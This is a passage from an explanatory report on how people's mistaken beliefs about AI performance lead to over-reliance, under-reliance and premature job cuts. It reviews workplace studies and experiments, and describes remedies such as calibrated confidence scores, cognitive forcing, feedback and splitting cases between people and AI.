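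People may also be pretending less than they used to. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, suggests that overconfidence has become the bigger problem. If so, the reports managers hear are now more honest but still too favourable, and rules against exaggeration won't correct them.

### Cutting jobs too soon

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, admitting that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors when it decided that it didn't need the roles.

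The bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not necessarily how well the bot worked. The bot may have handled its calls well while customers called more often for other reasons. The error was discovered unusually fast because a queue of callers is easy to notice and the union had a strong reason to point it out. A firm that cuts the people who check contracts might not discover its mistake for years.

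In a hypothetical call centre with 100 agents, the manager cuts 30 jobs because he believes that AI will handle 30% of the calls, but it handles only 15%. The firm needs 85 agents and has 70. If the remaining staff cover the gap with overtime at one and a half times normal pay, the firm pays the equivalent of 92.5 salaries, 7.5 more than it would with 85 agents. If the manager had instead believed that AI would handle no calls, he would have kept all 100 agents and wasted 15 salaries, twice as much.

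Cutting too many jobs becomes the more expensive mistake if the staff can't or won't work the overtime, because 600 callers a day then get no answer. The firm may also have to recruit and train replacements after paying the previous staff to leave. An employee who finds that a tool does a task badly can go back to doing it by hand the same afternoon, but a firm needs longer to rebuild a team.

Few firms had made large cuts because of AI when Baslandze and colleagues surveyed them. Half of the executives said AI wouldn't replace any roles, and the answers implied that AI would reduce US employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, a group of UK executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. A cut in hiring is easier to undo than dismissals, although a firm that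 stops training beginners may run short of experienced staff later.

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, argues that cutting jobs can also reduce what a firm gains from AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he describes research on hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more AI-related job cuts. Share prices barely changed on average after the layoff announcements, which suggests that investors didn't expect the cuts to add much to the companies' value.

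Ma and his colleagues also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and firms whose employees felt worse about AI tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that job cuts make people fear AI, and that this fear offsets the productivity gains AI could bring. This is plausible because a worker who expects to lose her job to a tool has little reason to show her manager how well it works.

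The evidence for the last step is weaker, because a firm in trouble may have low productivity, unhappy staff and layoffs all at once. Not all the cuts come from a wrong belief about AI, either. Some companies cut jobs to free up money to invest in AI. Others may have wanted to cut jobs anyway and found AI a more attractive explanation than falling sales. To show that a wrong belief caused a cut, a researcher would need to know what the managers expected the tool to do and what it actually did.

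### Holding back

Firms can also lose output by waiting too long. About 40% of the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey didn't invest in AI in 2025. Their main reasons included immature technology, uncertain capabilities, untrained staff and privacy concerns. The first two are beliefs about performance, which can go out of date within months. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Menkhoff in which information about AI's potential changed firms' beliefs and made them more likely to adopt it. Some firms therefore hold back because of their beliefs, not only because the tools don't suit their work.

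The price of AI tools is rarely a good reason to wait. The typical small firm in the survey expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the typical large one $258. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, spending $357 pays for itself once AI saves her about nine hours a year, or 11 minutes a week. Workers' own estimates of the saving in mid-2026 averaged about 53 minutes a week, so the tool would cover its price even if those estimates were far too high. But training and undetected errors can cost much more than a subscription, and a firm with confidential data or little margin for error may be right to wait.

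The loss from waiting to adopt AI is hard to estimate. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI reported larger gains. But Yotzov and colleagues found that UK firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's effect by including advantages the users already had.

Employees may use AI at work even if their firm hasn't bought it. A 2025 MIT study found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026). This unofficial use reduces the output a firm loses by waiting to buy AI. But the firm can't check the work properly if it doesn't know where staff used AI, and managers who see good results may conclude that their staff don't need it.

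Some recent bans are narrower and easier to defend. Tangermann reports that the head of a technology recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after staff sent her too many of them. The messages may have saved their senders time, but she had to read them all. Her rule makes sense if reading them took longer than writing them without AI would have, and recruiters can still use AI for other work.

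## How large the losses are in workplace data

Most experiments on wrong beliefs about AI last an hour or two and use tasks that researchers chose. Payroll records, code repositories and company surveys cover months or years of ordinary work. They show what changed after people began using AI, but rarely what those people believed about it.

### What counts as a loss

Discussions of AI and productivity often confuse three quantities:

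- error in the estimate = perceived gain − measured gain
- loss against not using AI = output without AI − actual output
- loss against the best use of AI = best possible output with AI − actual output

The best possible output is what the same people could produce with the same tools if they always delegated the right tasks to AI and checked its work when they should. Only the shortfall from this output includes the full loss from wrong beliefs, because it counts the gains people missed. The shortfall can also include losses from other causes, such as weak incentives to check.

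Suppose a legal team does 50 contract summaries and 50 payment-schedule calculations a week. Each takes as long as the invented task: 60 minutes by hand, 10 to delegate and 20 to check, with 200 minutes lost to an unnoticed error. The tool succeeds on 95% of the summaries and 45% of the calculations. The team believes it succeeds 70% of the time on both, so it delegates and checks everything. The weekly hours, including time lost to errors, are:

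| | Summaries | Calculations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| What the team does | 27.5 | 52.5 | 80.0 |
| Best use of AI | 16.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

The team saves 20 hours a week compared with not using AI, but it loses about 13 hours compared with the best use, which is to skip the checks on summaries and do the calculations by hand. Its estimate of the gain is correct because 70% is the tool's true average, so a survey would find no error in it. A comparison with the previous year would show an improvement.

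METR's first trial measured how wrong developers' estimates were and how much slower they were with AI than without it, but not how fast they would have been if they had used AI only where it helped. Researchers could estimate the best use of AI for fact-checkers and radiologists because they had a reference answer for every statement or X-ray, but such answers are rarely available in ordinary work.

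### Time savings and pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers had jobs that chatbots could affect strongly, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They answered in late 2024, when most chatbot users used ChatGPT.

Users said how often they used a chatbot and roughly how much time it saved them on those days. Humlum and Vestergaard converted the answers into a share of working hours. For example, they counted 15 to 60 minutes saved on one day a week as 37.5 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. The average saving was 3.0% overall and ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing staff.

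They then looked for an effect on pay, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in users' pay − change in similar non-users' pay

Humlum and Vestergaard found that users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Earnings have changed almost equally in both groups since then. The estimates rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2%. They also found no effect on pay among daily users, or among people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use.

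The pay records can't show that the workers imagined their savings. If a worker became 3% more productive and her employer passed on half of the gain, her pay would rise by 1.5%, which is too little for this study to rule out. Her employer might also pass on nothing. The result for people who reported large savings is harder to explain this way, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention overestimation as one possible reason. Another is that workers accept the same pay in return for easier work. Workers seem to have been right about their pay, since 97.7% of users said AI hadn't affected it.

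The study doesn't measure output, so it can't show how much users gained or how much more they could have gained. But its results suggest that some workers may use AI too little. About 41% of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, chatbot or training had tried a chatbot at work, compared with 93% of those whose employers offered all three. Firms' age, size and productivity did little to explain which employers encouraged AI use, so many people doing similar work had very different access to help. Some of the workers who hadn't tried a chatbot may have had little to gain from one, though.

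### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of the developers' AI use.

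The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with co-workers' output in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. Other changes at the company, or benefits of AI that reached everyone at once, could explain the rest.

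Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Two methods that compared new users only with people who hadn't yet started estimated average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but that may be because productive developers use AI more. Heavy use also doesn't always go with large gains. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which the least experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the gains.

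The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked only about one extra day a month. He and colleagues therefore think the extra code was mostly real work, though they didn't measure its value.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

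This could be over-reliance, if the missing reviews would have prevented enough harm to justify the effort. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only when someone notices a fault. Fewer people were now reading the code, and some faults take years to cause trouble.

He and colleagues didn't ask developers how much they thought AI helped, so the study can't show whether wrong beliefs reduced the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Developers who expected AI to help equally on every project might have used it too much on old code, as METR's first trial also suggests. To test this, researchers would need to know what the developers expected and how long each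 task took.

### From code to finished software

Employers usually want working software, not code changes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

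They studied three generations of tools between 2022 and 2026. The first suggested code as the developer typed, the next wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the latest worked on a task alone. The first generation increased commits, which are saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. With all three, the effects at each stage were:

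| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

A developer who judged her productivity by how much code she produced would greatly overestimate how much more software AI helped her finish. Demirer and colleagues didn't ask developers for such estimates, so the table doesn't show whether anyone made this mistake. It also doesn't show that developers used AI badly, because even someone with accurate beliefs about AI has to test and review the code before releasing it.

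The number of releases may understate the gain. A release can contain any number of improvements, so a 30% rise in releases could reflect a much larger rise in work. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, by amounts that vary across marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience.

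### People with AI against the better of the two

Experiments can come closer to measuring how much is lost compared with the best use of AI, because researchers can test people and the AI separately. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

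People working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, if the AI alone averaged 80, people working with it would average 77.7. That can still be better than not using AI. If people alone averaged 70, working with the AI would raise their score by 7.7 points, but copying its answers would raise it by another 2.3. According to Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, people with AI usually did beat people alone in these experiments.

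According to MIT Sloan, combining people and AI worked better on tasks that people do better than the AI, and on tasks that involve creating content, including with generative AI. The overall loss must therefore come from tasks where people weren't better than the AI. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while people who are worse than the AI often reject its good answers. The result for content creation matters for offices because writing and editing is the most common use of AI at work.

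The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes. The researchers pooled the diagnoses, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. Comparing joint results with the better of the two alone can therefore understate what people lose when they combine their judgment with the AI's badly.

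It is uncertain how far the average applies to current tools, because the experiments are more than three years old. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and the combination of people and AI fell short on tasks of that kind. Agarwal and colleagues' prediction for fact-checkers using GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies behind the average and found that most didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. It also found tentative evidence that people with AI did better in studies that gave this feedback. This suggests that part of the loss came from beliefs about the AI that people had no way to correct.

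### When surveys and chat logs disagree

Many workplace studies depend on data about which tasks people use AI for. Researchers can get this data by asking workers or from AI companies' records of conversations. Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues compared the two. Their survey showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. In the AI companies' data, software had sorted conversations into the same list of tasks.

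Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports correlations with the survey of 0.11 for OpenAI's data, 0.10 for Microsoft's and 0.34 for Anthropic's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Editing documents makes up more than 15% of OpenAI's conversations, but only 2.4% of workers have jobs that list it as a task. The software that sorts conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it records a lawyer's request to improve a paragraph of a contract as editing rather than as drafting a contract. Directing an organisation's operations accounts for 4.1% of AI uses in the survey but 0.0% in OpenAI's and Microsoft's data.

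Voss's title treats the survey as a record of what people actually did, but the comparison can't show which source is right. The researchers didn't link each worker's survey answers to that worker's conversations. The sources also count different things, since someone who has 200 conversations about one task counts 200 times in a company's data but once in the survey. The low correlations therefore don't show that workers misremember how they use AI.

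Studies that use conversations with AI to decide which occupations use it most can put the wrong occupations in the high-use group. They may then find no effect on jobs or pay even where there is one. Conversation data are also a poor guide to over-reliance. Editing a contract and editing a lunch invitation may look alike in the data, but an unnoticed error in the contract does far more harm.

Bick and colleagues' survey misses uses of AI outside the ten tasks it lists, and people who describe their AI use correctly can still misjudge how much time it saves. The study by He and colleagues avoids the sorting problem by matching each developer's tool records to that developer's code. Humlum and Vestergaard match workers' survey answers to their pay, but still rely on workers' reports of their AI use and time savings.

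### Other explanations for small gains

Firms may gain little at first because they need time to reorganise. In this pattern, which economists call a productivity J-curve, output stays flat or falls while a firm trains people and changes how they work, then rises. In the Danish survey, about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting chatbots into existing work. The software company took ten months to reach its target, which also fits this pattern. But its developers' average gain didn't rise steadily. It was about 32% three months after they started using AI, 27% after six and 41% after nine. Slow reorganisation also can't explain why the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the time they had spent on individual tasks.

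The evidence for bottlenecks is stronger. If AI speeds up coding but not reviewing, unreviewed code piles up. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25, which means that extra code makes up for very little missing review. In a simplified version with one stage of each and equal weights:

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³]^(−1/3)

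Here, 1 is the level before AI. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and doubling it again brings the total gain to 25%. More code alone cannot raise output by more than 26%, but doubling both code and review doubles output.

AI may ease the code review bottleneck as well as cause it. In *Intuition to Evidence*, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) report that review times at their own company fell by 31.8% after it gave 300 engineers AI tools for writing and reviewing code. They compared the six months before the code-writing tool was introduced with the six months after. The AI reviewer was already in use during the earlier period, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. They also report that 85% of developers were satisfied with the AI reviews, but this doesn't show how much time the developers thought the tool saved.

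Workers may also spend the time they save on something researchers don't count. About 85% of Danish users who saved time said they put some of it into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. If those tasks are useful, the gain is real even though pay and hours stay the same. But AI also creates work, and about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking its output or making sure people used it properly. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly to deal with their students' use of it.

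Some of the extra output may be worth little. Apps that nobody uses fit this explanation, although customers may need more time to find them. A developer can know exactly how much faster AI makes her and still build an app that nobody wants because she misjudged her customers.

All four explanations could hold even if everyone judged AI correctly, so a small gain isn't evidence of wrong beliefs. But wrong beliefs can increase the output lost to a bottleneck. Suppose a manager sees that AI has doubled the code her firm writes and concludes that more coding tools will double the software it finishes. In the simplified example, buying tools that double the code again would raise output from 21% above its original level to 25%. Doubling the firm's review capacity instead would have raised output to twice its original level.

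### What the studies measured

None of the workplace studies estimates how much output a whole firm loses compared with its best use of AI. The main results, including those from experiments and executives' surveys, are:

| Study | Loss or gap | Measure | Tools from | Beliefs measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Developers thought AI cut their time by 20%, but it added 19% | Error in the estimate; loss against not using AI | Early 2025 | Yes, time saved |
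| Yu and colleagues | People overestimated the saving by 48 seconds per task | Error in the estimate | 2024 | Yes, time saved |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 19 points fewer correct recommendations on a task chosen because AI failed it | Loss against not using AI | 2023 | No, only general views of AI |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers | 2.2 points less accurate than an ideal user | Loss against the best use of AI | 2024 | Partly, confidence in their own judgment |
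| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.23 standard deviations worse | Gap from the better of person and AI alone | Mid-2023 or earlier | Not in the combined result |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Perceived gain of 1.8%, implied gain of 0.6% | Gap between two estimates by the same executives | 2025 | Yes, firm's productivity |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users reported saving 3% of hours; no effect on pay above 2% | Reported savings; change in pay compared with non-users | 2023–2024 | Yes, time saved |
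| He and colleagues | No loss found; 1.5 to 2.1 times as many pull requests | Gain over developers' earlier output | 2025–2026 | No |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits up 180%, releases up 30% | Gain over similar developers a year earlier | 2022–2026 | No |

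## What corrects wrong beliefs about AI performance

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, experience with a simulated AI moved people's estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should have, even though the conditions for learning were almost ideal. The AI was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about images. Participants did ten tasks of each kind, and chose each time whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. After each task, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had answered themselves, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next task right.

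### One update, done properly and by halves

How far an estimate should move depends on how firmly someone holds it. Biswas and colleagues measured this by asking participants in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate should then move after each result by:

step = (result − Bayesian estimate so far) ÷ (n₀ + t)

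The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of results seen so far, including this one, and n₀ is the number of past results that the starting belief is worth. Suppose a user believes that a tool succeeds 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen four results (n₀ = 4), and the tool fails on its first task (t = 1). Her estimate should change by (0 − 0.80) ÷ 5 = −0.16, from 80% to 64%. Participants' steps averaged 0.52 times the Bayesian ones, so a typical participant would have lowered the estimate only to about 72%.

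| | Bayes' rule | Steps 0.52 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 80% | 80% |
| After one failure | 64% | 72% |
| After ten tasks, three of them successes | 44% | 61% |

In the invented task, delegating and checking breaks even when the tool succeeds 50% of the time, so after ten tasks a user who followed Bayes' rule would go back to working by hand. The slower learner would keep delegating and lose an average of 12 minutes per task with a tool that succeeds 30% of the time. Ten tasks are too few to show whether she would eventually catch up.

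Biswas and colleagues also count it as a mistake that participants carried their estimates from one kind of task to the next. This seems strict, because a real model that is good at one thing is often good at others. But participants relied more on their impression of the AI than on how accurate it had been. After the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs at the end of one task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task had no detectable effect on their first estimate for the next.

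A 10-point increase in people's confidence in the AI raised their odds of delegating to it by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in their confidence in themselves lowered those odds by about 14%.

### Why experience teaches less at work

Employees rarely get such complete feedback, because someone who does a task by hand doesn't find out how the tool would have done it. In the invented example, an employee who believes that a tool succeeds 40% of the time, when it actually succeeds 95% of the time, will do the task by hand and lose 40 minutes every time. Even by her own pessimistic estimate, trying the tool once and checking the result would take 66 minutes on average, only six more than working by hand. The trial would be worth the extra six minutes because what she learns could save her 40 minutes a task, although she would probably need several successes to change her mind.

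People who delegate to AI may not hear about its failures. Errors often surface months later, or a colleague fixes them without telling anyone. If a tool fails on 20% of tasks and its user hears about one failure in four, even a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly will come to believe that it fails on only 5%, and will stop checking work that she should still check. Time savings are even harder to observe. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, using a chatbot strengthened people's belief that it was faster.

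A correct belief can also go out of date. METR measures AI models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, a rate that would make it eight times as long after a year. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Specialists also struggle to keep up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts of AI's programming ability that felt much too conservative only a month later.

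Fast improvement is a particular problem for careful users, because their old test results can keep their estimates too low. Suppose a tool succeeds on 12 of the 40 tasks an employee tests, so she rightly works by hand. The developer then releases a model that succeeds 90% of the time. If she adds the new results to her old record, she will need more than 20 new tasks before her estimate rises above 50%. A colleague who saw the old model succeed on three of ten tasks will need just over five. The careful employee may never collect those results, because her low estimate leads her not to delegate. Another colleague, who never tested anything and always assumed a 90% success rate, now happens to have the correct estimate.

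Users can correct outdated beliefs by starting a new record of results for each model, or at least by giving old results less weight. But new models aren't necessarily better at everything. Newsroom America reports that METR's update found weaker results on work that requires judgment, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the trends imply that models can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicate, and 41 times as long as Google's data indicate. A user who updates her beliefs from headlines could easily go from underrating a tool to overrating it.

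### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool could show how likely each answer is to be right, which would help users decide which answers to check. The figures have to be calibrated. If a tool that is right 80% of the time shows "95%" beside every answer, users will check too few answers and won't know which ones are most likely to be wrong.

In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues got accurate probabilities from GPT-4o in two steps. They asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true" as its next word. They then sorted the statements into 200 groups by this probability and replaced each statement's probability with the share of statements in its group that were true. A firm could use the same method if it had many past cases with known answers.

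GPT-4o's accuracy was lower when the researchers asked it for a probability (67.5%) than when they used its next-word probabilities (73.3%). Newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol don't readily provide next-word probabilities, and the probabilities they give when asked often look rounded.

In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. They were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's probabilities and 72.3% with them. They did equally well (72.5%) when each probability they saw was one of only three values (24%, 57% or 81%). A simple red, yellow and green display might therefore be enough, although these participants saw numbers rather than colours.

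Accurate probabilities clearly helped, but a display of the AI's confidence does nothing about people's overconfidence in themselves.

### Explanations and forced first answers

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations did for the physicians who gave up correct answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

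This makes sense if explanations help mainly by making answers quicker to check. If a contract summary gives a clause number for each statement, the purchasing manager can check each one against the contract in minutes. The clause numbers won't help her notice that the summary omits the renewal clause, because she would have to read the contract to find it.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others were given designs known as cognitive forcing, in which they had to answer first, click a button to see the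 suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, though they still did much worse on them than people without AI. But it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people got about 72% of those right when they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people reject more of the AI's good suggestions as well as more of its bad ones.

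This tradeoff gets worse as AI tools improve. If the same percentages held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a better AI, but it suggests reserving forced answers for tasks where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

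But forcing doesn't always reduce reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the AI's influence on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Requiring employees to give their own answer before they see the AI's also takes time. An employee can make a first guess about a photograph in seconds, but if she has to write her own contract summary before seeing the tool's, the tool saves her no time. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about 15 minutes on it, but someone who is asked for a first answer fifty times a day may learn to type anything to dismiss the request.

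### Training and feedback

Training has had disappointing results so far. Even with training, the BCG consultants were misled by GPT-4 and the doctors in Pakistan were affected by planted errors.

General knowledge about AI may not help people judge a particular tool. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire expected more of the AI before seeing any results. Expecting more isn't necessarily a mistake, but it differs from knowing that the AI would fail on most of the grammar tasks. Training that teaches people where a tool fails is more useful, though someone has to update the training whenever the model changes.

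Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the fact-checking and radiology experiments, told Krass that teaching people to combine probabilities properly is hard. He also suggests training the AI to concentrate on information that its users aren't already looking at. Radiologists would then be right to treat its predictions as separate evidence.

Giving people feedback on their own accuracy might bring some of the gains that Caplin and colleagues calculated for well-calibrated users. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites experiments in which correcting people's self-confidence helped them delegate more sensibly and improved joint results. It also cites evidence that people's reported trust in AI can differ from how much they rely on it. A firm should therefore judge any remedy by how its staff use AI afterwards, not by their survey answers.

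Showing people the right answer each time may not be enough. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after every statement, but their accuracy barely improved over 30 or 40 statements, possibly because people can't see a pattern in single results. A summary such as "you were certain about 20 answers, and 14 were right" might work better. People would need only a few seconds to record how sure they are before seeing each result. This method can't work where nobody knows the right answer.

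### Dividing the cases

A firm can also avoid the damage from a wrong belief without correcting it. It can let the AI decide some cases and people decide the rest, instead of asking people to combine their judgment with the AI's on every case. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three of the more than 100 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis divided the work this way.

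The best arrangement in Agarwal and colleagues' second stage let the AI decide when it estimated the chance that a statement was true at below 33% or above 69%. People decided the cases in between and could see the AI's estimate. A simpler version used a slightly narrower middle range and didn't show people the AI's assessment of each case.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
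| People decide everything, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the probabilities | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probabilities | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

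The times are averages over all statements, including those that people never saw. Dividing the cases beat every other arrangement and took less than half as much human time as letting people decide every case. It also nearly matched the 75.3% that a statistical program achieved by combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities as well as possible. Showing people the probabilities for uncertain cases added almost nothing, probably because a probability near 50% contains little information.

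This is the strongest result for any of these remedies, but it comes from yes-or-no questions with known answers. A contract summary has no single probability of being right, and a firm can't set the cut-offs without past cases to test the AI on. Nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident, so nobody catches its confident mistakes. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the firm should set the cut-offs by harm as well as accuracy.

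The arrangement adapts fairly well to new models. Agarwal and colleagues predict that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of statements best left to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the advantage over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. A firm would make this adjustment automatically if it kept the same cut-offs and recalculated the new model's probabilities. If it instead kept giving people nearly half of the cases, it would give them about three times as many as it should.

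### What a firm can measure for itself

These experiments mostly lasted an hour or less and used other people's tasks, so a firm can't assume the results apply to its own staff. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, explains that laboratory experiments are good at isolating a cause, while field experiments show how people behave in real work. A firm can run a small field experiment by randomly choosing which tasks its staff do with AI.

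The manager should list the tasks before anyone knows which ones will use AI, and ask workers to forecast how long each would take both ways. The times then reveal what AI does, and the forecasts reveal how wrong people were about it. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed in each group is:

tasks per group = 16 × (standard deviation of times ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

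If task times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and the firm wants to detect a saving of 10 minutes, it needs 256 tasks with AI and 256 without. If AI really saves 10 minutes, doing 256 tasks without it wastes about 43 hours. A firm that does 500 such tasks a day would recover those hours in a day, but a team that does ten a week would need almost a year to finish the test, and the model would probably change before then. Adjusting for workers' forecasts, as METR did, can reduce the number of tasks needed.

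The test fails if workers hold back the tasks they most want to use AI for, as happened in METR's follow-up. Listing the tasks first reduces this problem, but people can still leave tasks off the list. If workers use agents, the firm should record both how long the workers spend on each task and how long the task takes to finish.

Faster work may also be worse, so someone has to check its quality without knowing who used AI. Reviewers need a list of facts or requirements to check, because reviewers who rely on general impressions favour fluent writing, as they did in the consultants' experiment. Reviewers can sometimes recognise AI writing, which makes the review less blind.

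Measuring a tool's error rate through review takes longer when errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors in n pieces of work, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. In the version of the invented task where an unnoticed error wastes 2,000 minutes, skipping the check makes sense only if the tool fails less than about 1% of the time. To be reasonably sure that it does, the firm would need around 300 reviews with no errors, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

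Reviewers can also look for under-reliance by running the tool on a sample of work that staff have already done by hand. For the invented task, running the tool on 30 past cases and checking the results would take 15 hours. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 95% one, and the firm can repeat the test with each new model. The results will understate the tool's ability if staff relied on unwritten knowledge that nobody has given the tool.

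Records of rework are the cheapest measure. Whoever corrects a piece of work notes how long it took, what was wrong and who sent it, and the firm passes this on to the sender, who learns of failures she would otherwise miss. Busy people forget to fill in the records, which also leave out errors that nobody has found yet. The records need to cover work done without AI too, or the firm will blame AI for mistakes that people were already making.

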